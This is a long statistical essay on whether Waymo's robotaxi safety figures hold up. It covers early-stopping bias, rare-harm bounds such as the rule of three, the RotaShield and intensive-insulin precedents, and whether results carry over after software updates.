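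Much of this disagreement is about which kind of bias matters. *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* (2026) distinguishes unconditional bias, the average error over every way a trial might have turned out, from conditional bias, the average error given that the trial stopped early. Unconditional bias matters more to someone pooling many trials, and Goodman and his co-authors were mostly right about pooling. Conditional bias matters more to someone with a single trial, and Bassler and colleagues were right to warn doctors who act on one stopped trial. It also matters more to anyone judging Waymo, because there are no similar fleets to average Waymo's results with.

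### How large the bias is under good rules

Later work suggests that a well-run trial can keep the exaggeration small. Asikanius, Wolbers and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features*, report that the conditional bias can be substantial when a trial stops early for benefit. But they cite Freidlin and Korn's finding that it is usually not much larger than in comparable successful trials that ran to their planned end. Stopping early has a negligible effect on the estimate if the trial has a sound monitoring plan and collects at least half its planned information.

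In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials, modeled on a typical trial that stopped early, to estimate how much early stopping exaggerates benefit. They assumed that half of new drugs do nothing and that most of the others have modest effects. About 5% of the trials stopped early, after a median of 72 events. Those trials reported a median risk reduction of 55%, while the true median was 39%, and 89% of them overstated the benefit. When the same kinds of trials ran to completion, the successful ones reported a reduction of 32%, compared with a true reduction of 27%. In much larger trials that stopped after nearly 600 events, the figures were 28% and 26%.

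Two of their other results bear on Waymo. A stricter threshold for stopping barely reduced the overestimates, so a very small p-value doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Having more events did reduce them, but it took about 250 to keep the typical overestimate below five percentage points. In their simulation, fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a drug that was actually harmful, which gives some reassurance that early stopping rarely mistakes harm for benefit, even though it often gets the size of the benefit wrong.

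All these estimates depend on knowing how researchers decided to stop a trial. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026) points out that without a firm rule, nobody can know how large the bias is in a particular trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns that unplanned looks at the data after very few events run a high risk of catching it "at a random extreme."

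Statisticians can adjust an estimate for early stopping, but they haven't agreed on a method. Adjustments for conditional bias make the estimate less precise and, as Asikanius and colleagues note, can even make a trial that stopped for benefit appear to show none. Most researchers still publish the unadjusted estimate. Reviewers who pool trials must also decide how to handle those that stopped early. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, recommends repeating the analysis without them, but *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* also describes the argument that removing them does more harm than keeping them.

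Small studies can exaggerate effects even when they aren't stopped early. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes*, a 2026 analysis, found that small trials of COVID-19 treatments gave more favorable results than large ones, with an average ratio of 0.85. For small trials that came out before the first large one, the ratio was 0.81. The difference probably came partly from selection and partly from poorer quality, since the small trials had more problems with missing data and outcome measurement.

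### Insulin in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even if they don't have diabetes. Until about 2000, doctors usually treated it only when it was very high. Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues, at a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether using insulin to keep blood sugar normal was better. They assigned 1,548 patients to a target of 80 to 110 milligrams per deciliter or to conventional care, in which staff gave insulin only above 215 and then aimed for 180 to 200.

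*Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (2001) reported a trial that researchers in Leuven had stopped early after an interim analysis. In intensive care, 35 of 765 patients on intensive insulin had died, compared with 63 of 783 on conventional care, an apparent reduction of 42%. Unlike most reports in Montori and colleagues' review, the paper also gave an estimate adjusted for repeated interim analyses, a 32% reduction with a confidence interval from 2% to 55%. The 42% figure became famous. Guideline committees soon recommended tighter control of blood sugar, and many hospitals adopted it for patients quite unlike those in Leuven.

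The next results were less impressive. In 2006 the same team reported a trial of 1,200 patients in a medical intensive care unit. Of those on intensive insulin, 37% died in the hospital, compared with 40% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A German trial of patients with severe sepsis stopped intensive insulin treatment early because too many patients had dangerously low blood sugar.

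NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients reported in 2009, was large enough to settle whether hospitals in general should aim for normal blood sugar. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients on intensive insulin had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) whose doctors aimed for 180 or below. Intensive insulin, which had earlier seemed to prevent two in five deaths, now appeared to cause about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the intensive group and 0.5% of the other.

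The winner's curse may explain some of the difference between the two results, since the Leuven trial rested on 98 deaths and NICE-SUGAR on 1,580, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Doctors in Leuven gave patients large amounts of sugar intravenously from the start, which may have made high blood sugar more dangerous and insulin more useful. The comparison group in NICE-SUGAR also had better-controlled blood sugar than Leuven's, which left less room for improvement. In 2023 the Leuven group reported a trial of more than 9,000 patients that withheld early intravenous feeding, and tight control neither shortened their stay in intensive care nor reduced deaths.

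A reader of the first trial in 2001 would have had trouble telling how much of the benefit came from luck and how much from local conditions. Enrolling more patients in Leuven would have corrected for luck, but only trials in other hospitals could show whether the benefit depended on how Leuven treated its patients.

### Waymo's published reductions over time

If Waymo's early results were exaggerated in the same way, its reported benefit should have shrunk as the miles accumulated. The table shows its successive totals. Waymo first reached 127.2 million miles in data through September 2025, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) confirms. Waymo rounds its published figures, but the number of serious crashes can be calculated from the percentage and the number of crashes avoided.

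| Data through | Rider-only miles, millions | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | Serious crashes: Waymo / human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 85%, later revised to 80% | not evaluated | – |
| June 2024 | 22 | 73% | not evaluated | – |
| June 2025 | 96 | 80% | 91% | about 2 / 22 |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 81% | 90% | 3 / 30 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 82% | 92% | 3 / 38 |
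| March 2026 | 220.6 | 82% | 94% | 3 / 50 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 82% | 95% | 3 / 58 |

The drop from 85% to 73% looks like a typical early exaggeration. The first figure was based on three injury crashes in 7.1 million miles. A 73% reduction at 22 million miles implies about 17 crashes in total, so there were roughly 14 in the next 15 million miles, more than double the earlier rate. The low early count may have been chance. If 17 crashes were spread randomly over 22 million miles, there would be about a one in seven chance of three or fewer occurring in the first 7.1 million.

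The later rise is harder to interpret because Waymo changed its method in October 2024. Weighting the human benchmark by location raised it by 29%, but the wider injury definition and a review of older cases added six crashes to Waymo's count. Applying both changes to the 22-million-mile record gives a reduction of about 72%, so the changes nearly cancel out. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from driving after June 2024. Under the newer definition, Waymo had roughly 1.0 injury crashes per million miles up to that point and 0.7 over the next 105 million. Better software, chance or a different mix of roads could explain this.

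The reduction has stayed at 82% since December 2025. Waymo (2026) presents this consistency as evidence of robust performance, noting that it also added airport trips, connected its San Francisco Bay Area service and included Atlanta during that time. But the totals are cumulative. Of the 271.3 million miles in the latest release, 81% were already in the previous one, so the overall percentage would barely change even if the newest quarter had gone rather badly.

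Subtracting each total from the next gives the figures for each separate period. Each city's benchmark also changes between releases (San Francisco's fell from 7.25 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles between the last two), so the final column uses the June 2026 benchmarks throughout.

| Period | Miles, millions | Waymo's injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Below the June 2026 benchmark |
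|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 79% |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 83% |
| January–March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 | 0.68 | 83% |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 | 0.53 | 87% |

The crash counts are approximate, since Waymo may reclassify an old crash in a later release. The January to March row also includes all of Atlanta's earlier miles, because Waymo added that city to its totals in March. The 87% for the latest quarter isn't proof of further improvement, because with 27 crashes the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 91%, and someone may still report an injury from a recent crash.

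These separate periods also allow a fair test of Slotkin's claim. His December 2025 essay used data through June 2025, so nothing from October onward could have influenced when he chose to write. In those nine months, Waymo had about 89 injury crashes, 84% fewer than the 569 expected from the benchmark. This is close to the extra follow-up that Mueller and colleagues recommend for drug trials, and the result held. Chance selection therefore explains little of the 82%, although this test can't detect an error in the human benchmark.

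Pooling old and new driving creates a different problem, because the average could hide a recent improvement or decline. Waymo says it combines all its software versions because smaller groups would give less reliable results and because researchers commonly do this with other safety systems. It also says that newer miles dominate because the fleet has grown so quickly. This is true, but more than half of the injury crashes in its current total happened before October 2025.

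Waymo's handling of Atlanta shows how selection could still bias the results. Waymo left Atlanta out of its December 2025 release because the city's results were not yet statistically significant, and added them once they were. Following this practice everywhere would tend to add cities with good results sooner than cities with mediocre ones. So far it makes almost no difference. Leaving Atlanta out of the June 2026 total changes the reduction from 82.1% to 81.8%, and Atlanta's own figure rose slightly after it joined, from 86% to 87%. It would be safer to add each city at a mileage fixed in advance, whatever its results.

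### Three serious crashes

The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes has mostly grown over time, whereas an exaggerated early result would be expected to shrink. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put the reduction at 85% over 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. It then rose to 91%, slipped to 90% when a third crash entered the count, and rose again to 95%. The increase since September 2025 came about because Waymo's count stayed at three while the number predicted by the benchmark rose from 30 to 58.

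Nine months without another serious crash isn't strong evidence that the cars have improved. If three crashes happened at random over the 271.3 million miles, all three would happen in the first 127.2 million about 10% of the time. The count could also rise, because the police reports for the most recent crashes are the most likely to be missing.

We can compare this with the medical evidence by treating the human benchmark as a control group that drove the same distance. The injury comparison would contain about 1,200 events, well above the 500 at which Bassler and colleagues stopped finding large gaps. The serious-injury comparison would contain 61, slightly fewer than the median truncated trial in Montori and colleagues' review. The 7.1-million-mile study would have had only 23 events.

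Shrinkage is a simple way to correct for a small sample. It moves an extreme result part of the way toward what a skeptic would have expected. Suppose the skeptic began with an imaginary record of five crashes where the benchmark predicted five, meaning no benefit. Adding that record to the real one lowers the 2023 injury result from 85% to 68%. It leaves the current injury result at 82% and lowers the serious-injury result from 95% to 87%. The choice of five is arbitrary, and a more doubtful skeptic would pick a larger number. But the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the serious-injury reduction has a lower limit of about 85%, which is close to the 87% from shrinkage.

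If the true reduction in serious crashes were 85% rather than 95%, the case for Waymo's cars would be hardly any weaker, but the fleet's own serious crashes would be three times as frequent. Waymo estimates that, at 4 million miles a week, its cars are involved in one fewer serious crash every eight days than human drivers would be. With an 85% reduction, that would become one fewer every nine days. The fleet would be involved in a serious crash about once every seven weeks instead of once every five months.

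## Bounding rare and catastrophic harm

Slotkin's fifth premise is that any harm too rare to have shown up yet is too small to cancel the benefit. Crash statistics are least useful for testing this premise. Waymo's 271 million miles are plenty for counting injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about six fatal crashes over that distance. A software fault that strikes hundreds of cars on one day might not turn up in several billion miles. Still, a record without a particular harm puts some limit on how common that harm can be.

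### The rule of three and RAND's mileage estimates

Suppose a harm occurs at an average rate of λ per mile and a fleet drives n miles without it. Under the Poisson model, the chance of such a clean record is exp(−λn), which shrinks as λ rises. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is therefore given by:

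**exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n**

The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so people call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. It could be far below that or only just below. The 3 becomes 4.7 if the harm has happened once, 6.3 if it has happened twice, and 7.8 if it has happened three times.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would show only that the cars were no worse than average. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph covers 21.9 million miles a year, so this would take about 12.5 years. The report's other estimates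 for deaths are much larger, and recalculating them from its formulas confirms them all.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Deaths the calculation assumes | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 0 | 12.5 years |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 96 | 400 years |
| Show that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths is safer (50% chance of success) | 5 billion | 43, against 54 for human drivers | 225 years |
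| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 99, against 124 | 518 years |
| Show that a fleet with 5% fewer deaths is safer (80% chance) | 215 billion | about 2,230, against 2,350 | nearly 10,000 years |

The estimate of billions of miles assumes that the cars are only slightly better than human drivers, though people often quote it without saying so. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If a fleet really had 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of passing the same test.

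RAND's formula would give only 177 million miles for that case. It relies on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which describes small counts poorly. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this criticism of the RAND estimates and of similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo. The problem hardly affects the figures in the table, because the first uses an exact method and the rest involve dozens of deaths or more. Kalra and Paddock limit the approximation to more than 30 expected events. But for a fleet as good as Waymo's appears to be, the formula underestimates the miles needed by a factor of three.

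### The RotaShield vaccine

Drug regulators learned about rare harms from a vaccine against rotavirus, a gut infection that hospitalized more than 50,000 American children and killed a few dozen each year in the 1990s. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998 after it prevented most severe cases in trials.

The trials had also found intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Because about twice as many infants got the vaccine, at least five of the six cases would occur in that group 39% of the time even if the vaccine did not affect the risk. The label listed the condition as a possible reaction, and doctors began vaccinating.

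By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Investigators later compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not, and found that the risk was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Experts mostly settled on an estimate of one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

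At that rate, the original trials would have produced about one extra case. Although they were well run and large enough to prove that the vaccine worked, they were far too small to detect the problem.

The trials of the next two vaccines, both reported in 2006, were more than four times as large, with 68,038 infants in the RotaTeq trial and 63,225 in the Rotarix trial. The rule of three suggests why they were so large, since ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants without a single case, and an equal number on placebo doubles the total. Some infants develop intussusception without being vaccinated, so the researchers had to compare the groups. They counted 6 cases on RotaTeq and 5 on placebo, and 6 on Rotarix and 7 on placebo. Even with 68,000 infants, the RotaTeq result was compatible with a risk six times as high as on placebo. Surveillance of many more infants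 later found that both vaccines do cause intussusception, in somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because they prevent far more illness than they cause.

RotaShield might have passed that test too. With about 4 million American births a year, one case in 10,000 comes to 400 blocked bowels, most of them treatable, against tens of thousands of hospital stays for rotavirus. The balance favored the vaccine even more in poor countries, where rotavirus killed several hundred thousand children a year. After the withdrawal, those countries had no replacement vaccine until 2006. Once a rare harm is found, someone still has to estimate its size to judge whether it cancels the benefit.

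### Two deaths in Waymo's record

When Zipper wrote his January 2026 article, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, and neither was blamed on the Waymo. One was the San Francisco crash of January 2025, in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars. The other happened that September in Tempe, Arizona, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another vehicle and later died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

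Matthew Raifman, a transportation safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Zipper a simple calculation. Two deaths in 127 million miles is one for every 64 million. American drivers average about one for every 80 million, so Waymo's death rate was about 25% higher. Raifman called deaths per mile "the most accurate measure of safety that we have," but agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for clear conclusions.

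The second remark matters more than the first, because chance could put the observed rate of a fleet with two fatal crashes well above or below its true rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, and the American average of 1.25 is well within it.

The comparison also mixes units, because the national figure spreads each death over the miles of every car involved and Waymo's doesn't. Teoh and colleagues instead counted drivers in fatal crashes in the areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. They found 4,895 over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At this rate, human drivers would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. Waymo was in two, so its rate is 29% lower than the human rate by this measure, rather than 25% higher. Neither difference is strong evidence, because the evidence value for a halved crash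 rate is almost exactly 1, which means the data fit a halved rate and the human rate about equally well.

The number of deaths in Waymo crashes through June 2026 still seems to be two, though a missing police report could change that. This is an inference, because Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. Its total of crashes with serious injury or worse has stayed at three since September 2025, and both fatal crashes appear to be in that total. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and mentioned only one death, the motorcyclist's.

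| | Through September 2025 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles | 127.2 million | 271.3 million |
| Fatal crashes | 2 | 2 |
| Rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.7) | 0.7 (0.1 to 2.7) |
| Expected at the Insurance Institute's human rate | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Compared with that rate | 29% lower | 67% lower |
| 95% interval for the comparison | 91% lower to 158% higher | 96% lower to 21% higher |
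| Evidence value for a halved rate | 1 | 5 |

By Raifman's method, Waymo now has one death per 136 million miles, about 40% better than the average driver. Nine months earlier, the same method rated Waymo worse than average. The result reversed because no further deaths occurred, so the measure was never very informative.

The newer figures lean in Waymo's favor, but an evidence value of 5 is well short of the usual threshold of 20. With no more fatal crashes, the value would reach 20 when the fleet reaches about 400 million miles, probably in early 2027. Each further fatal crash would add about 63 million miles to the distance needed.

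Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that police were investigating a crash in Phoenix that involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so the crash could add two to its total of serious crashes if both cars were driverless and were hit. The fleet had probably driven around 350 million miles by mid-November. At that distance, the evidence value would be about 12 with two fatal involvements, but only 3 with four.

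The two sides of the public argument often talk past each other because they have different outcomes in mind. Zipper's headline was that "we still don't know" whether robotaxis are safer, and The Argument published a reply titled *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The reply rests on serious injuries, which Waymo's cars cause or suffer about a tenth as often as human drivers. Its conclusion is sound for serious injuries, but deaths might not follow the same pattern, although it would be strange for a fleet to avoid nine-tenths of severe crashes and none of the fatal ones.

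### Waymo's reconstructions and Koopman's 2 billion miles

Waymo accepts that it can't yet show a lower death rate. It argues instead that its cars are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, which it lists as speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and passengers without seat belts. The argument is convincing for the first three, since software doesn't get drunk or distracted by a phone, but seat belt use depends on the passengers, and some don't buckle up.

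As further evidence, Waymo simulated the 72 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. In 52 runs, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and no crash followed. In 39 runs, it replaced the other driver. It avoided 32 of those crashes, made 4 less severe, and did not change the remaining 3, in which someone hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

The two real deaths fit this fairly well. In both, another vehicle came from behind, and it is hard to see what a careful driver in the Waymo's position could have done. But Waymo built both the software and the simulation, and the simulation can't reveal new kinds of crash.

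Koopman has made two estimates of how far Waymo must drive. The first, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, applies the rule of three in round numbers. Showing at least 100 million miles between fatal crashes takes 300 million miles without one. Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and at 5 to 7 miles a ride, Koopman expected this to take about 20 years. Waymo has grown since then, and by June 2026 it had driven nearly 300 million miles. Those miles were not free of deaths, however, and two fatal crashes raise the requirement to about 630 million miles.

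He has since told Zipper that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 44 fatal crashes over that distance by the Insurance Institute's rate, and a fleet with roughly a quarter fewer would pass an ordinary statistical test. So 2 billion miles is a sensible figure for detecting a moderate benefit, though Waymo would need fewer if it prevents most fatal crashes. Waymo (2026) reports driving over 4 million miles a week, and would reach 2 billion in about eight years if its fleet stopped growing.

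Koopman says his arithmetic holds only if software updates never introduce a new defect, and that real software doesn't behave this way. He told Zipper that nobody knows whether "next Tuesday all of a sudden it'll be a death machine." The next step of the argument considers whether a fleet should restart its mileage count after an update, but Koopman's remark also points to a weakness in every bound calculated so far.

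### When many cars fail at once

The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, which is close enough to true for ordinary crashes. A Waymo collision in Phoenix doesn't make one in Atlanta more likely. RotaShield's injuries were also independent, so vaccinating more infants in a trial steadily tightened the bound on the injury rate.

A common-cause failure, a single fault that can affect many vehicles or systems at once, breaks the assumption that deaths occur independently. A flaw that kills 50 people on a single day, once every 5 billion miles on average, would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to RAND's figure for human drivers. If those deaths occurred independently, a fleet would have only a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. Because they occur together, the chance is 95%, even though the average death rate is the same.

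San Francisco had a mild example on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, traffic lights went dark, and stopped Waymos blocked major intersections. Waymo said a few days later that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and the cars waited in the road.

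Each car acted reasonably on its own. The failure came from a resource they all shared, and no amount of driving with the traffic lights working would have revealed it. According to Zipper, Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, had suggested that remote staff might be part of the problem. The journalist Junko Yoshida pointed out that no outsider seems to know how many remote workers there are per car. Estimating how large an outage the system could handle would require that ratio.

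A more worrying case occurred in Wuhan in early April 2026. Understanding AI reports that robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, appeared to shut down across the city, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seemed to follow. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced that its cars had covered more than 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, so outsiders can't tell how much harm was done.

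For failures like these, the useful measure of exposure is the number of times the shared condition has occurred. A fleet that has been through one citywide blackout without a death has had one trial, however many miles it has driven. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula is simple: after n trials without the harm, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After three blackouts without a death, the upper limit on the chance of deaths in the next one is 63%, and after ten it is 26%. The same method applies to faulty updates, lost network connections and cyberattacks, the last of which Kalra and Paddock raised in 2016.

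Rare, catastrophic harm is harder to dismiss as a fleet grows, because the worst day gets worse even if the average harm per mile stays the same. If a power cut strands every car in a city, a fleet ten times as large will block ten times as many places on the same night.

The crash count would also omit some of that harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers also exclude untouched vehicles. That is fair for comparing ordinary crash rates, but if the people in the truck had died, Waymo's results would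 not have included their deaths. A citywide stall could cause many crashes of this kind.

### How much testing can prove

Engineers had run into these limits long before there were commercial robotaxis. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND paper omits its two predecessors in aerospace, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Both concerned aircraft software, for which regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

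Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) asks whether a different statistical method could do better. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Suppose an assessor knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours works out as:

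**t / (t + s)**

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require observing a billion such hours first. Starting from stronger prior beliefs would help, but most of the confidence would then come from those beliefs rather than from the testing. Backup computers help less than one might hope, because copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, and programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

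Despite this limit, testing could still show that Waymo has a lower rate of ordinary fatal crashes than human drivers. At 25 mph, the Insurance Institute's human rate works out to one fatal crash in about 1.8 million hours of driving, and Waymo's cars have already driven around 11 million hours. But those hours are too few to show that a fleet-wide disaster is as rare as the aviation standard requires. Even if every hour counted as an independent trial, 11 million hours without one would show only that it happens less than about once in 3.6 million hours, and the standard is nearly 300 times stricter.

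Conservative Bayesian inference partly avoids the problem. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can defend that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the human one." The analysis then uses the prior that gives the least favorable answer among all those that fit the statement.

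With RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, the least favorable prior puts a 90% chance on a rate of 0.109 and a 10% chance on a rate just above 1.09. Each mile without a death makes the higher rate less likely. After 76 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that the cars are no worse than human drivers, compared with 275 million miles by the rule of three. An assessor who began only 50% sure would need 300 million miles, so the saving comes entirely from the prior confidence.

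Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to RAND's questions in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020). They found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. They also warned that careless attempts at caution can backfire. The first death causes a problem if the assessor has claimed only "no more than a tenth of the human rate." That claim allows for perfect cars, which the death rules out, so the least favorable prior would make the assessor's original confidence worthless. To avoid this, the assessor must also say how safe the cars could possibly be.

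A company could justify the 90% with its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but a regulator would have to decide how far to believe it. The method also adds little confidence about very rare disasters. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a fleet-wide catastrophe happens less than once in 100 billion miles, and a regulator wants to know whether it happens less than once in 10 billion. Waymo's 271 million miles without one would raise the worst-case confidence from 90% to 90.2%. Confidence therefore depends almost entirely on what engineers can show about the design, such as whether a bad update can reach every car before anyone notices, and what a car does in a freeway lane when it loses its connection.

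## Carrying results over to new software, roads and operators

A drug trial tests the same compound throughout, so its result describes the product that doctors will later prescribe. Waymo kept replacing its software, opened in new cities and began taking passengers on freeways while it accumulated its 271 million miles, so those miles don't describe one fixed product. Slotkin's sixth premise is that the benefit will carry over to further changes like these, and to companies that have never used Waymo's software.

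### Old miles and new software

Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after a major update. Henry Liu questioned whether it is fair to compare human drivers with a record that runs "from version 1.0 to 3.0." Both worry that an average over many versions may not describe the version now on the road.

Besides its arguments about sample size and the weight of newer miles, Waymo cites research on automatic emergency braking in which IIHS and the PARTS research consortium pool data on systems from several manufacturers. This research is a good precedent for measuring how much a technology has helped so far, but a weaker one for predicting how the next release will behave. Waymo agrees that predicting this is a separate and equally important question.

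Waymo relies on its safety case for that question, which draws on tests of the candidate software before each release. The acceptance criteria cover the vehicle, its driving and its daily operation. Waymo treats the crash statistics as a later check on this process, and argues that good results build confidence that the same process will work in new areas.

On this view, the old miles are mainly evidence about how Waymo approves software. If many releases have gone through the same process without raising the injury rate, the next one probably won't raise it either. I think this is Waymo's best answer to Koopman, but it has two weak points. Outsiders can check the crash record far more easily than the testing, and a process can be good at preventing crashes while missing other kinds of dangerous behavior.

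### What a full reset would cost

Suppose Waymo reset its count to zero after a major release and had to show again that its cars crash less than human drivers, using the anytime-valid test with r at 0.5 and a threshold of 20. To pass, the logarithm of the evidence value must reach 3.0. It rises by 0.5 for each crash the benchmark predicts and falls by 0.69 for each actual crash. Waymo has had 0.18 injury crashes for every one predicted, so the logarithm would rise by 0.5 − 0.18 × 0.69, or about 0.38, per predicted crash. At that rate, Waymo would pass after about 8 predicted crashes, or 2.1 million miles.

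The table repeats this for other outcomes, assuming that crashes continue at the average rate in Waymo's record through June 2026. The last column is for an imaginary small operator whose cars are as safe as Waymo's.

| Outcome | Miles needed after a reset | Waymo, at 4 million miles a week | An operator driving 300,000 miles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.1 million | 4 days | 7 months |
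| Serious injury or worse | 31 million | 8 weeks | 8 to 9 years |
| Death | about 500 million | 2.4 years | 140 years |

Waymo would therefore lose almost nothing by resetting its injury-crash count, and a lack of statistical power is no longer a good reason to publish only the pooled figure. In four weeks of driving, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with the 60 the benchmark predicts. That would put the reduction between 67% and 91%, which is precise enough to be useful.

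Serious injuries are a harder case because a strict reset would reopen the most important comparison for two months after every major update. If major updates came more often than that, the comparison would never be finished. No company could ever pass the comparison for deaths. The rule would be hardest on small operators, who could spend years proving the safety of software they had long since replaced.

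Analysts can compromise by giving old miles partial weight. Medical statisticians do something similar, called a power prior, when they add data from an earlier trial to a new one. They choose a weight between 0 and 1 and count each earlier patient as that fraction of a patient. At a weight of 0.1, Waymo's 3 serious crashes and 58 predicted ones become 0.3 and 5.8, which the analyst adds to the new release's figures.

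Here is how the choice of weight would affect a hypothetical release that has driven 20 million miles, over which human drivers would have had 4.2 serious crashes.

| Weight on the old record | Reported reduction if the new release has no serious crashes | Reported reduction if it has four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pooling) | 95% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 97% | 57% |
| 0% (full reset) | 100% | 5% |

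A release with four serious crashes would be about as dangerous as human drivers, yet the pooled figure would still show an 89% reduction. The full reset shows the problem immediately, but the 100% reduction it gives for the crash-free release is weak evidence, because software with 70% of the human crash rate would have about a 5% chance of matching that record.

The weight given to earlier miles should depend on how much has changed, and someone has to set it before the results come in. After a small map correction, the earlier miles might count at nearly full value, while after a change in how the software predicts other drivers' behavior, they might count at a tenth. A company that sets its own weights will be tempted to call most of its updates minor. Even an honest company may misjudge which changes matter, as Waymo found in 2025.

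### The school-bus recall

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, some Waymos stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had not caused this problem before. The August 20 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and should move.

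Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and later traced the first known incident to September 22. In October, its engineers noticed that the cars were passing buses more often, and found the fault. The company decided on October 30 to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but Waymo reported no collisions. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

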